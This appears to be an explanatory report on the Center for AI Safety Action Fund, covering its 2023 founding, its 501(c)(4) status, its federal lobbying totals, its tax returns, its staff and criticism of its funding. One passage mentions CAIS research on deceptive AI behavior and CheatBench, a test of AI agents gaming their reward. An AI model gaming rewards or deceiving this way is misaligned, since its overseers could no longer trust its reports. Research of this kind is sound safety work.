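# The Center for AI Safety Action Fund: the lobbying affiliate of the Center for AI Safety

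## What the Action Fund is and how it began

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund (the Action Fund) is an American nonprofit that lobbies on artificial intelligence policy at the federal and state levels. It began in July 2023 as the lobbying affiliate of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco research charity. The two have similar names and share a web domain and a leader, the machine learning researcher Dan Hendrycks, but they are legally separate corporations. Reference sites sometimes confuse them, and at least one has given the wrong founding year for the Action Fund as a result.

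On its website, the Action Fund calls itself nonpartisan and lists four priorities: American leadership in making AI chips, "compute security" (compute means the chips and data centers that run AI systems), the prevention of malicious uses of AI, and American leadership in international cooperation on AI safety. It had two employees at the end of 2023 and reported four for 2024, according to tax return data reproduced by Siviq, a site that profiles nonprofits. Leicht's July 2026 essay on political money and AI, *The Flood*, described the AI safety policy scene in Washington as "only a handful of advocacy organisations".

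### The Center for AI Safety and the statement of May 2023

Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang founded CAIS in 2022. CAIS's *About us* page lists Hendrycks as executive and research director and Zhang as co-founder. CAIS says its mission is to reduce "societal-scale risks" from AI, by which it means harms comparable to a pandemic or a nuclear war. It divides its work into research, field-building and advocacy.

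Most of the research is technical. CAIS staff look for ways to detect and remove dangerous or deceptive behavior in AI models, and to make models more reliable and harder to attack. One of the newest items on the Center for AI Safety's *CAIS AI Safety Research* page is CheatBench, a September 2026 test of how much AI agents game their reward by getting a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure.

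Field-building means getting more people to work on such problems and equipping them to do it. CAIS runs fellowships, competitions and workshops, and it publishes a newsletter for readers without technical training. One issue, *AISN #83* (October 2026), explained the voluntary accord that six AI companies had just signed at the White House. The most expensive item appears to be a cluster of 256 A100 processors (Nvidia chips built for AI work) that outside researchers can use for free. In 2023 the cluster supported 63 research projects and served more than 200 researchers, according to Impala Digital's *Center for AI Safety Inc*, a nonprofit data profile. Seventy percent of the users who answered a survey said that their project would not have been possible at the same scale without it. The survey is weak evidence of impact, since users have good reason to praise free computing, but the number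 of projects does show that CAIS was running real infrastructure when the Action Fund formed. CAIS is also larger than the Action Fund. Impala Digital puts its 2024 revenue at $10.2 million, nearly three times the Action Fund's $3.6 million.

CAIS became known outside the field through a one-sentence statement it released on 30 May 2023. The statement began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and placed that risk beside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had both won the Turing Award (the highest prize in computer science), and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) pointed out that Meta's leaders had not signed. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed by the time of the New York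 Times report by Roose (2023), *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*. CAIS now cites 600 signatories.

The sentence did not commit its signers to any law, agency or deadline, which probably helps explain how rivals in the same industry could all sign it. It also left open what a government should do. In the press release, Hendrycks said it was "not too early to put guardrails in place and set up institutions", but gave no further detail.

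The Action Fund formed about two months later, in July 2023, to press for particular bills and budgets. CAIS may have created it because the statement had caught politicians' attention and it now needed a body that could ask them for things, but the timing is the only evidence for this. Advocacy was already part of CAIS's mission, and the Action Fund added a legal body that could lobby freely. The day after the statement came out, CAIS's website listed "advocating for safety standards" as part of its mission, according to the copy that Loosley (2023) sent to a mailing list in *Hundreds sign statement "AI is a doomsday extinction-level risk"*.

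CAIS has since grown, and some of its newer parts are easy to confuse with the Action Fund. In June 2026 it appointed Devin Kim, formerly of Elon Musk's AI company xAI, as its president, and it set up a Washington organization called the Frontier Security Institute to connect AI developers with the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and Congress. The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Names Former xAI Leader Devin Kim President* (2026) presents the institute as an extension of CAIS. The institute is not the Action Fund, although both deal with Congress. Kim's title can also cause confusion, because the Action Fund's 2024 tax return lists Hendrycks as the fund's president.

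### Tax status, lobbying and the federal bodies involved

The terms 501(c)(3) and 501(c)(4) come from section 501(c) of the Internal Revenue Code, the federal tax statute, which lists the kinds of organization that pay no income tax. A 501(c)(3) is a charity. Its donors can deduct their gifts from their taxable income, and in exchange the law limits its lobbying and bans it from campaigning for candidates. A 501(c)(4) is a social welfare organization. It can lobby without a cap, but its donors get no deduction.

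CAIS belongs to the first group and the Action Fund to the second. InfluenceWatch's *Center for AI Safety (CAIS)*, a profile on a site that tracks advocacy groups, described CAIS's registration with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) as unclear as of June 2024. That appears to be out of date, since the Center for AI Safety (2025) describes itself as a 501(c)(3) in its terms of use, and Impala Digital lists it as one under its own taxpayer number.

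A 501(c)(4) also doesn't have to disclose its individual donors, which is why critics call such groups "dark money". In April 2026, Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* criticized a different AI safety group, Public First Action, for passing money from unnamed donors to super PACs (committees that can spend unlimited sums on campaign advertising). The Action Fund reported no political campaign activity for 2024, so the criticism about super PACs doesn't appear to apply to it, but the criticism about unnamed donors does, because the public version of its 2024 return withholds every contributor's name.

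Lobbying here means contacting public officials on an organization's behalf to influence laws or policy. The Lobbying Disclosure Act (LDA) of 1995 requires organizations that lobby the federal government to register and then report every quarter. An organization can hire an outside firm, which registers with the organization as its client, or it can use its own staff and register as its own client, as the Action Fund has done.

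In each quarterly report, the filer states its lobbying income or spending to the nearest $10,000, the issues and bills it worked on, the chambers and agencies it contacted, and the names of its lobbyists. It does not have to divide the money among the bills. Roskam's *Lobbying Report* (2026), for example, lists some twenty bills under a single issue code, and a reader cannot tell how much time went to each. Lobbying disclosures are therefore good evidence that an organization worked on a bill but poor evidence of how much work it did. The Act covers only federal lobbying, and California has its own registration system for people who lobby the state government.

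Much of the Action Fund's federal work has concerned the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. NIST can publish guidance on how to test an AI model, but it is not a regulator and can't fine a company for ignoring that guidance. Its office for testing advanced AI systems was called the US AI Safety Institute (AISI) until 2025, when the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

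Congress supports an office like AISI through an authorization, which gives it a basis in law, and a separate appropriation, which funds it for a year. AISI began without an authorization. On 29 July 2024 the Federation of American Scientists (2024) and two other organizations presented a letter from 50 groups asking the Senate Commerce Committee to authorize the institute within NIST. If an office exists only because an administration created it, an administration can also close it, and the 2025 renaming took no vote in Congress. The matter was still unresolved in July 2026, when Leicht called CAISI "embattled" and described a draft House bill, the Great American AI Act, that would strengthen and fund it.

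### Dating the foundation

The best evidence for the founding date is the Action Fund's 2023 tax return, which describes the organization as "having recently formed in July 2023" and working on obtaining 501(c)(4) status, raising money and starting its programs. Two data sites, Intellispect's *Center For Ai Safety Action Fund Inc* and Cause IQ's *Center for AI Safety Action Fund*, reproduce that passage, but they are not independent sources because both copied the same return. The 2024 return also gives 2023 as the year of formation.

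Longterm Wiki's *Center for AI Safety Action Fund* entry instead lists the Action Fund's founding year as 2022, the year CAIS was founded, but a note further down gives July 2023 as its formation date. The entry also places the headquarters in Washington, whereas the Action Fund gives the IRS an address on Montgomery Street in San Francisco.

The Action Fund was incorporated in July and became a working lobby in September. The IRS recognized its 501(c)(4) status that month, though the exact day is uncertain. InfluenceWatch dates the determination letter to 29 September, while the letter's file name contains the date 6 September. The Action Fund's federal lobbying registration took effect on 11 September, and it hired Varun Krovi as executive director the same month.

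Krovi was the only full-time officer in that first year. Hendrycks, the president, worked five hours a week without pay, and Bri Treece, the secretary, worked fifteen, also unpaid. The Action Fund raised $718,870 in gifts by the end of December and spent $139,139, about three quarters of it on pay and payroll taxes. It paid nothing to outside lobbying firms. It entered 2024 with roughly $606,000 in cash, more than four times what it had spent so far, and had that money on hand when its first big legislative fight began.

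July 2024, which is also sometimes given as a launch date, is when CAIS hosted a reception on Capitol Hill. Washington AI Network's *Center for AI Safety hosts DC launch event featuring CAIS’ Dan Hendrycks* (2024) dates the reception to 24 July, which was a Wednesday, but gives the day as Tuesday in the text and Thursday in a photo caption. The date is probably right, since the text and caption agree on it and the article came out on 29 July.

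The Action Fund still had a visible part in the evening. Krovi welcomed the crowd of more than 100 and introduced Representative French Hill, an Arkansas Republican, who gave the opening remarks. Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, then discussed Congress's approach to AI with the CNN journalist Pamela Brown, and Hendrycks sat on a panel with Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype and a CAIS board member. Four House Democrats and the chiefs of staff of three senators came. The reception introduced CAIS to Washington, but the Action Fund was already a year old and had been registered to lobby for ten months.

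### Timeline

- July 2023: The Action Fund formed as a California corporation.
- 11 September 2023: Its first federal lobbying registration took effect.
- February to May 2024: State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the most advanced AI models, and the state senate passed it in May. The Action Fund was one of three sponsors, as InfluenceWatch records. In California a sponsor is an outside group that proposes or champions a bill, and the legislator who carries it is the author.
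- 24 July 2024: CAIS held its launch reception in Washington, with Krovi as the opening speaker.
- March and April 2025: The Action Fund published a statement on *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper from CAIS, on 6 March. On 18 March it sent the Trump administration recommendations for its AI Action Plan, and on 29 April it announced that it was joining a group called the ASAP Coalition. The dates come from the list of posts on the website of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund.
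- September to December 2025: It turned to chip policy in public. Two posts, on 24 September and 10 December, argued for the Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress that would require location verification (a technical check that an exported AI chip is roughly where its export license says it should be).
- March 2026: The Center for AI Safety Action Fund formally endorsed the bill on 2 March, more than five months after it had begun to argue for it. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 26 March.
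- After March 2026: The endorsement was still the newest item on the Action Fund's list of posts in November 2026. The federal record of its lobbying registration has a later change, from 30 July 2026. That suggests that the registration was still live in the summer, although a new address or telephone number would be enough to account for it.

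## Why the lobbying is done by a separate legal body

CAIS could have lobbied Congress under its own name, because American law lets charities lobby within limits. The Action Fund's entire spending in 2023 would probably have been within CAIS's limit, but its spending in 2024 would almost certainly have exceeded it.

### What each body may do

Charities and 501(c)(4)s often work in pairs. Each has its own board, books and tax return, even when the two share a leader, an office and a name. Employees can work for both if the affiliate pays its share of the cost. If CAIS lent the Action Fund a researcher for a week to help lobby on a bill without charging for it, CAIS would be spending charitable money on lobbying and would have to count that week's pay against its own lobbying limit.

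A charity can pay for its affiliate's research or public education if the grant agreement restricts the money to those purposes. If the agreement allows the affiliate to lobby with the money, the IRS can treat the grant as the charity's own lobbying. A grant from the affiliate to the charity does not carry this risk.

In tax law, lobbying means trying to influence legislation, such as by urging a senator to vote for a bill. Urging the public to call the senator is also lobbying, which the law calls grassroots lobbying. A charity can publish a balanced analysis of a bill, testify at a committee's written request, or advise an agency such as NIST on a standard without lobbying.

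The charity can't campaign for or against candidates, but a 501(c)(4) can, as long as campaigning isn't its main activity.

### The cap on a charity's lobbying

By default, lobbying must not be a "substantial part" of what a charity does, and the law does not define "substantial" numerically. Under section 501(h) of the tax code, a charity can file a short form to be held to a dollar limit instead, based on how much it spends on its exempt purposes that year. The limit is 20% of the first $500,000, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of everything above that, up to a maximum of $1 million.

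For a charity that spends $10 million, the first three bands allow $100,000, $75,000 and $50,000 of lobbying. The remaining $8.5 million allows another $425,000, for a total of $650,000. The charity can spend at most a quarter of that total on grassroots lobbying. The allowance reaches its $1 million ceiling at $17 million of spending. A charity that exceeds its limit pays a 25% tax on the excess, and it can lose its exemption if its lobbying averages more than 50% over the limit across several years.

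The same calculation for CAIS uses its 2022 expenses from Cause IQ's *Center for AI Safety* profile and its approximate 2024 budget from Impala Digital. Both figures are totals, but the limit is calculated without some fundraising costs, so the true caps may be slightly lower.

| | Spending | Cap on all lobbying | Cap on grassroots lobbying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example charity | $10,000,000 | $650,000 | $162,500 |
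| CAIS, 2022 | $816,760 | $147,514 | $36,879 |
| CAIS, 2024 | about $7.2 million | about $510,000 | about $127,500 |

The Action Fund spent $139,139 in total in 2023, including payroll and legal fees. That is less than the lobbying cap CAIS would have had based on its 2022 spending, and CAIS was growing. So CAIS did not need to create an affiliate in July 2023 to stay under the cap, unless it was already planning for a much larger operation.

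In 2024 the Action Fund paid $501,237 in lobbying fees, according to the tax return data on Siviq. That is nearly as much as CAIS's $510,000 lobbying cap. If CAIS had done the Action Fund's work itself, its higher spending would have raised the cap to about $630,000. The fees would still have left only about $129,000 for lobbying by employees, less than a quarter of the Action Fund's payroll that year. Since lobbying is the Action Fund's main business, its employees' work would very likely have pushed CAIS over the cap.

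This assumes that CAIS has made the 501(h) election, and neither Cause IQ's nor Impala Digital's profile of CAIS shows whether it has. Schedule C of CAIS's tax return should show this if CAIS reported any lobbying, since charities that have made the election fill in a different part of that schedule. Without the election, CAIS would face the "substantial part" test, which gives a cautious charity even more reason to move its lobbying elsewhere.

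The cap therefore explains why the Action Fund is useful now better than it explains why the fund was created. The simplest explanation is that its founders were planning ahead, since setting up a corporation and getting its tax status recognized takes months. A separate body also makes it easier to show that deductible gifts to CAIS are not paying for lobbying.

The freedom to back candidates doesn't seem to be why the Action Fund was created as a separate body. It has no election spending on record, and its 2024 tax return, which covers that year's elections, reported none. Any spending on the 2026 midterms would go on a return that isn't due until 2027, although direct spending on federal races would appear sooner in Federal Election Commission filings.

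### The tax returns for 2023 and 2024

Most sizable tax-exempt organizations file a Form 990 with the IRS each year, and most of the form is public. The Action Fund files under taxpayer number 93-2442608. The 2023 figures below come from Intellispect and Cause IQ, and the 2024 figures come from Siviq.

| | July–December 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $718,870 | $3,577,153 |
| Expenses | $139,139 | $2,394,762 |
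| Pay, benefits and payroll taxes | $106,636 | $570,202 |
| Outside lobbying fees | $0 | $501,237 |
| Legal fees | $16,415 | $476,914 |
| Other outside services | $0 | $765,098 |
| Net assets at year end | $579,731 | $1,762,122 |
| Employees | 2 | 4 |

Revenue grew fivefold between the two returns, though the first covers only half a year. Nearly all of it came from gifts, and the rest was $44,787 of investment income in 2024. The Action Fund ended 2024 with enough reserves to cover almost nine months of spending at that year's rate. The IRS received the previous return in mid-November 2024, and Krovi signed the 2024 return on 17 November 2025. On the same schedule, the 2025 return would arrive in November 2026.

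The Action Fund spent most of its money on its own staff in 2023, but in 2024 almost three quarters went to outside lobbyists, lawyers and other contractors. It charged nearly all of the legal fees to its programs rather than to administration, which suggests that the lawyers worked on policy and not just corporate paperwork. Some of that work may have been on SB 1047, the only bill named in the return. Siviq's data doesn't break down the largest item, $765,098 for other services.

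The Action Fund reported on its return that no contractor had received more than $100,000 from it in 2024. But its outside lobbying, legal and other fees came to $1,743,249, so for that to be true it would have needed at least eighteen contractors. Four employees could conceivably manage that many, but a mistake on the form seems at least as likely.

Krovi received $80,208 for his first months in 2023 and $293,975 in pay and benefits for 2024. Siviq puts his pay in the 95th percentile for similar nonprofits. The Action Fund's team page describes him as a former Capitol Hill chief of staff with more than fifteen years in policy and advocacy. Nathan Calvin, the senior policy counsel, received $132,280 in 2024. Hendrycks again worked five hours a week without pay.

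### Directors and ties to CAIS

CAIS's leaders ran the Action Fund from the start. Hendrycks was president of both, and Treece, the Action Fund's secretary in 2023, was CAIS's chief operating officer. Cause IQ lists both organizations on the same floor of 505 Montgomery Street. The 2023 board also included Krovi as a director and Kelsey Lawler as treasurer. Anthony Barrett, who worked one hour a week, replaced Lawler in December.

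By the end of 2024 the board had shrunk to two voting members, and the Action Fund reported that one was independent. It listed only three people among its directors, officers and best-paid staff: Krovi, Calvin and Hendrycks. Under the IRS's instructions, a director who is also a paid employee can't count as independent, which leaves only Hendrycks if the list is complete. But a director employed by a related organization can't count either, and Hendrycks runs CAIS, which paid him $119,465 in 2022. If CAIS still employed him in 2024, he could count as independent only if CAIS was not a "related organization" in the IRS's sense.

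The Action Fund reported on its return that it had no related organizations. The IRS's test is based on control, so two nonprofits are generally related if one can choose most of the other's directors, or if the same people make up most of a board. Sharing a president and a name is not enough. On the same return, however, the Action Fund reported that its accounts were part of a consolidated audit, which normally covers organizations under common control. Siviq's data don't name the other organization, but CAIS is the obvious candidate. Accountants and the IRS use different tests, so both answers could be correct.

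An organization with related organizations has to file Schedule R, which names them and reports many of the larger transactions with them, including grants, loans, shared employees and reimbursed costs. The Action Fund filed no Schedule R for 2024, so the public cannot use its return to check whether it pays CAIS for staff time and office space, or how much.

The Action Fund reported no gifts from related organizations in 2023, but that figure would not include a gift from CAIS if the Action Fund already regarded CAIS as unrelated. In 2024 it made no grants, to CAIS or anyone else, and paid $17,540 for office space. That is very little for four employees in downtown San Francisco and would be consistent with paying a share of someone else's rent. It also received $98,798 worth of donated services or facilities that year. These could have been CAIS's staff time or desks, in which case CAIS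 may have had to count part of the value as lobbying. They could equally have been free work by an outside firm.

### Who pays for it

The public copy of the return's schedule of large contributors, Schedule B, leaves out their names, addresses and the amounts they gave. Since 2020, a 501(c)(4) has also been allowed to leave donors' names off the copy it sends to the IRS, as long as it keeps them in its own records. The return alone doesn't show how many donors gave the $3.5 million in gifts for 2024.

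The available information about the Action Fund's funding comes from its donors. Jaan Tallinn, the Skype engineer who sits on CAIS's board, gives much of his money through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which asks a panel of recommenders to judge applications. Its 2024 round was expected to distribute $19.86 million. The Action Fund reportedly received $1.6 million in that round and CAIS $1.1 million. If the Action Fund recorded the whole sum in 2024, Tallinn supplied about 45% of its gifts that year.

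The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2024 S-Process Round* (2024) also suggested how other donors might add to the round. Of another $10 million, the Action Fund would have received $290,000 and CAIS $640,000. These are recommendations, not grants, but they show that the Survival and Flourishing Fund treated the two as separate recipients.

It is doubtful whether the Action Fund received a further $1 million from Tallinn in 2024. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Center for AI Safety, Action Fund* lists the grant, but the record the site used to confirm it names CAIS as the receiving charity. It is safest to leave the grant out of the Action Fund's total.

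The Action Fund was still raising money in 2025. The forum discussion *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors?* listed it among advocacy groups, with the note "Actively looking for funding."

### The charge that billionaires fund the lobbying to protect AI companies

Bordelon's *AI doomsayers funded by billionaires ramp up lobbying*, published by POLITICO in February 2024, is the best-known criticism of this funding. It reported that CAIS and the similarly named Center for AI Policy had registered their first lobbyists in late 2023, and that each had spent close to $100,000 on lobbying in the last quarter of that year. The registration attributed to CAIS was the Action Fund's. An earlier POLITICO report, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, described how Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker financed mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz,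 paid the salaries of AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. The 2024 article presented direct lobbying as the next step.

Critics told POLITICO that the talk of extinction was a smokescreen to head off regulation of harms AI was already causing, such as discrimination and lost jobs, and to promote rules that would make it harder for small companies to compete with large ones. The article connected this to funding, since both groups drew on funders with close links to the AI industry. It named Open Philanthropy and Lightspeed Grants, which Tallinn backs.

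Calvin replied by email for the Action Fund, saying that the risks of AI "remain neglected" and that the technology's development was in danger of outrunning efforts to deal with them. He defended the cause but didn't address the money, so a critic could agree with him and still think the donors are self-interested.

The claim of billionaire funding is well supported for CAIS. Grantable, a site that compiles grants from tax returns, records $9.2 million to CAIS in 2023 from Good Ventures, Moskovitz's foundation, which makes grants on Open Philanthropy's advice. It also records $333,333 from OpenAI's nonprofit in 2024 for safety research. Impala Digital lists Good Ventures among CAIS's funders again in 2025. For the Action Fund, the public evidence points to Tallinn, not Moskovitz. Good Ventures' recorded grants went to CAIS, though they could have freed up other CAIS money for the Action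 Fund.

The claim about motive is weaker. In the month the article appeared, Wiener introduced SB 1047, which the Action Fund went on to sponsor and which would have put safety duties on developers of the most advanced models. A group trying to prevent regulation altogether would be unlikely to sponsor such a bill. The charge about competition is harder to dismiss, because a safety rule can help large companies if smaller ones can't afford to comply, whatever its supporters intend. The article's clearest example, a call for permits to develop "high-risk" systems, came from the Center for AI Policy, not the Action Fund. Whether the charge applies to the Action Fund depends on which developers its own bills would cover.

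In November 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, blamed public distrust of AI on a $1 billion "Doomer Industrial Complex" with Moskovitz among its backers, as Fortune (2025) reported. The critics of 2024 had made the opposite accusation, that such money protected AI companies from regulation. Both aims can't be the donors' main purpose, and knowing who the donors are doesn't settle which, if either, is.

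## Lobbyists and spending in the federal disclosures

The Action Fund can keep its donors' names private, but it must report what it spends on federal lobbying. Secondary sources that draw on its filings give totals of $80,000 for 2023, $270,000 for 2024 and $310,000 for 2025. Some sources give higher totals for 2024 and 2025 because they add the income of outside lobbying firms, which the Action Fund's own totals should already include.

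### Who has to register and what counts

An organization that lobbies with its own staff must register if it spends more than $16,000 on lobbying in a quarter. A lobbying firm must register separately for each client that pays it more than $3,500. These thresholds come from the Clerk of the House's *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance*, revised in 2025. They were slightly lower when the Action Fund registered in September 2023.

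The organization must also have at least one employee who qualifies as a lobbyist, meaning someone who makes more than one lobbying contact and spends at least 20% of their working time on lobbying over three months. An employee below that threshold who occasionally visits Congress doesn't have to be named, but the cost of the visits still counts toward the total.

Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act (LDA), a lobbying contact is a communication with a member of Congress, a congressional aide or a senior executive branch official. Alliance for Justice's *Lobbying Disclosure Act Thresholds* (2025) notes that these communications can concern how the government runs its programs as well as legislation. The LDA is broader than tax law in this respect. A charity can advise the Commerce Department on running CAISI without lobbying in the IRS's sense, but the same conversation with a senior Commerce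 official can count under the LDA. Most career staff at NIST are too junior to count, so a conversation with one of its scientists about a testing standard doesn't appear in the disclosures.

The LDA is narrower in other respects, excluding state lobbying, comments submitted to an agency's public consultation and, in general, appeals to the public. *Congress Updates LDA Guidance* (2010), a newsletter from the law firm Wiley, explains that grassroots lobbying counts only if the filer chooses tax definitions. The Action Fund could therefore run a large public campaign for a bill and report only the cost of its meetings about the bill.

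Filers tick a box on the quarterly form to show which definition of lobbying they use. Method A uses the LDA's definition. Methods B and C use definitions from the tax code, which include state and grassroots lobbying. Two organizations with identical spending can therefore report different totals. The Action Fund probably used Method A in 2024, because the $270,000 it reported was far less than the $501,237 in outside lobbying fees on its tax return.

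A registration must also name any affiliated organization that contributes more than $5,000 to the registrant's lobbying in a quarter and takes an active part in planning, supervising or controlling it, according to *2025 Lobbying Disclosure*, a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. If CAIS met both conditions, the Action Fund would have to name it, even though the Action Fund told the IRS that it had no related organizations. If the registration does not name CAIS, CAIS could still have contributed a smaller amount, or a larger one without taking an active part in the lobbying.

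Some organizations also include money that doesn't belong in the reports, such as the cost of lobbying state governments, according to ProPublica, which runs a database of lobbying filings.

### The annual totals

Most published figures for the Action Fund's lobbying spending are annual. The exception is Bordelon's report in POLITICO that it spent close to $100,000 in the last quarter of 2023. TIME, using data from OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that tracks money in politics, put its total for all of 2023 lower, at $80,000.

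The two figures don't quite fit, since spending in one quarter can't exceed spending for the whole year. "Close to $100,000" may be a loose description of $80,000. The Action Fund spent $139,139 in total that year, so its tax return is compatible with either figure. But $80,000 is almost exactly what it paid Krovi for his first months, and it would have arrived at that number if it counted all of his time, and little else, as lobbying. The match could be a coincidence, but $80,000 is still the better figure to use because it comes from compiled data.

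OpenSecrets reportedly shows $270,000 in lobbying spending for 2024. Longterm Wiki gives $490,000, which adds $160,000 for Akin Gump, one of Washington's largest law and lobbying firms, and $60,000 for Michael Best, a law firm with a lobbying arm. For 2025, Longterm Wiki gives $420,000, combining $310,000 from the Action Fund's own reports with $110,000 for Michael Best. It describes the 2025 figure as verified from Senate records, but the site's automated check marked it "unverifiable" in April 2026 because the link led only to the Senate's search form. The numbers may well be right, but readers would have to search for the filings themselves to check them.

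Adding the firms' income to the Action Fund's own total would count the same money twice if the Action Fund followed the rules. The LDA requires an organization that lobbies for itself to estimate its total lobbying expenses, as Akin Gump explained in a client alert, *New Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2009). These expenses include employees' pay, office overhead, payments to lobbying firms and the share of any trade association dues that goes to lobbying.

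Suppose the Action Fund spends $40,000 on its own staff's lobbying in a quarter and pays a lobbying firm another $30,000. The Action Fund should report $70,000 in expenses, and the firm should report $30,000 in income. Adding the two reports gives $100,000, which counts the firm's $30,000 twice.

The table shows the totals under both assumptions. The Action Fund paid no outside lobbyists in 2023, so the problem doesn't arise until 2024.

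| | 2023 (from 11 September) | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action Fund's own reports | $80,000 | $270,000 | $310,000 |
| Akin Gump's income | $0 | $160,000 | none listed |
| Michael Best's income | $0 | $60,000 | $110,000 |
| Total if the Action Fund's reports include the firms | $80,000 | $270,000 | $310,000 |
| Amount left for staff and overhead in that case | $80,000 | $50,000 | $200,000 |
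| Total if the Action Fund's reports omit the firms | $80,000 | $490,000 | $420,000 |

The Action Fund's federal lobbying spending grew by about 15% in 2025 if its reports include its payments to the firms, and shrank by about 14% if they don't.

The rule favors the lower totals, but there is some reason to doubt that the Action Fund followed it in 2024. If it did, only $50,000 of that year's $270,000 paid for its own staff and overhead. That is about 17% of Krovi's pay and benefits alone, which is less than the share of working time that makes someone a lobbyist. Rounding could explain some of the low figure. Each quarterly figure can be off by up to $5,000, so the true amount could be as high as $110,000. Krovi and his colleagues may also have spent much of the year on SB 1047, which wouldn't count.

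In 2023, the Action Fund reported $80,000 for less than four months of lobbying by its own staff. At that rate, a full year would cost about $260,000, close to the $270,000 it reported for 2024. It may therefore have reported only its own costs in 2024 and left out its payments to lobbying firms. If so, Longterm Wiki's total for that year is right. The same problem doesn't arise in 2025, when the lower total leaves a more plausible $200,000 for staff and overhead.

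Comparing the quarterly reports could settle the question. If Akin Gump and Michael Best together reported clearly more income in some quarter than the Action Fund reported in expenses, the Action Fund must have left out at least some of their fees. Until someone makes that comparison, $270,000 and $310,000 are the best figures for what the Action Fund reported, but they are better treated as the low end of a range for its actual 2024 spending that reaches $490,000.

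The annual total for 2026 isn't available yet because the fourth-quarter report isn't due until January 2027. Registered lobbyists and their employers also report political contributions twice a year, and the Clerk of the House's *Notices and Announcements* (2026) gives 30 July as the deadline for the mid-year report. The Action Fund's registration record changed that same day, so someone may have updated it while filing the contribution report. The change could also reflect a move, since the record now gives an address at 555 Montgomery Street instead of 505.

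### Outside firms and the gap in the tax return

The firms' reported income also bears on two oddities in the Action Fund's 2024 tax return.

If Akin Gump earned $160,000 from the Action Fund for federal lobbying, the fund's statement that no contractor had received more than $100,000 was almost certainly wrong. Even if rounding inflated the firm's reports in all four quarters, it would still have earned about $140,000 from the fund.

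The return also lists $501,237 in outside lobbying fees, about $281,000 more than the two firms' combined federal income of $220,000. Lobbying in California is the most likely explanation, because the Action Fund was sponsoring SB 1047 that year, but the return combines federal and state fees, so it doesn't confirm this. If the whole difference went to California, the Action Fund spent more on outside lobbyists there than in Washington in 2024.

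By 2025 the firms' role in federal lobbying had shrunk. Longterm Wiki's count no longer included Akin Gump, though Michael Best's income had nearly doubled. The Action Fund's choice of firm may have been partly political. Republicans controlled the White House and both chambers of Congress from January 2025, while the Action Fund's leading policy staff came from Democratic offices. Reince Priebus, Donald Trump's first White House chief of staff, went to work at Michael Best after leaving the administration.

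### Varun Krovi, Nathan Calvin and Brian McGrail

Krovi was an experienced lobbyist when he joined the Action Fund in September 2023. He had been chief of staff to Brenda Lawrence, a Democratic congresswoman from Michigan, where he ran an office with 18 employees and a budget of $1.3 million. He then became director of technology and appropriations at Invariant, a Washington lobbying firm, and represented companies on AI, privacy and the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidized American chip factories. He next worked at a nonprofit working on technology to prevent pandemics. In March 2023 he moved to another lobbying firm (Cozen O’Connor Public Strategies, 2023), where he stayed until he joined the Action Fund.

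Krovi had helped Lawrence get a seat on the House Appropriations Committee, which writes the annual spending bills, and had then specialized in appropriations as a lobbyist. This experience was useful to the Action Fund because it wanted money for NIST.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund credits him on its team page with a "key role" in shaping the CHIPS and Science Act and NIST's Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to handling the risks of AI. His earlier biography from Cozen O'Connor lists the CHIPS Act among the issues he handled for clients but doesn't mention the framework. Many lobbyists worked on the CHIPS Act, and it is hard to check how much any one of them shaped it.

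Calvin was the Action Fund's senior policy counsel in 2024, when it co-sponsored SB 1047 with Encode, an AI policy group. By October 2025 he was Encode's general counsel. The Action Fund's 2024 tax return lists his pay for the year but not the dates he worked, so he could have left at any point from late 2024 on.

McGrail joined in February 2025 as policy lead and senior counsel. He had been a senior adviser to Don Graves, the deputy commerce secretary under President Biden, according to *Brian McGrail*, an author biography on the national security law site Lawfare. At the department, he worked on technologies important to national security, according to *Brian McGrail*, a speaker biography from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. Before joining the department, he clerked for two federal judges and worked as a litigator.

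The Commerce Department contains both NIST and the bureau that licenses exports of advanced chips, so McGrail knew the department responsible for the Action Fund's main federal causes. He arrived about seven months before the Action Fund began publicly arguing for the Chip Security Act. It may have hired him with chips in mind, but his background would have been just as useful for its work on NIST.

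McGrail was still with the Action Fund in late 2025, when the Berkman Klein Center listed him for a discussion of AI on 5 November. In November 2026, the Action Fund's team page named only Krovi. McGrail may have left by then, but the page also omits Hendrycks, whom the 2024 return lists as president, so it isn't a complete list of the people involved.

If McGrail was a registered lobbyist, the disclosures could settle the matter. The quarterly form has a line for lobbyists who are no longer expected to work for the client, so his name should appear there once he stopped. Lobbyists also have to list any senior federal or congressional job they held in the previous 20 years, and Krovi's time as chief of staff falls within that period.

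### How the spending compares

The Center for AI Policy, another small nonprofit focused on catastrophic risks, is the closest match for the Action Fund. Both groups registered their first lobbyists in the same months. ProPublica's *Lobbying by Center for AI Policy, Inc* lists an early filing that names the lobbyist Jakub Kraus and a bill to label AI-generated content. By 2025 the center had three in-house lobbyists and used no outside firms. One had more than sixteen years of experience in the House, and another had advised Representative Anna Eshoo on technology.

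The center spent $77,591 on lobbying in the first quarter of 2025 and $74,165 in the second, according to two pages on Legis1, a site that summarizes congressional and lobbying data. The sum, $151,756, is close to $155,000, half of the Action Fund's reported total for 2025. If the Action Fund spent evenly over the year, the two were lobbying at nearly the same scale.

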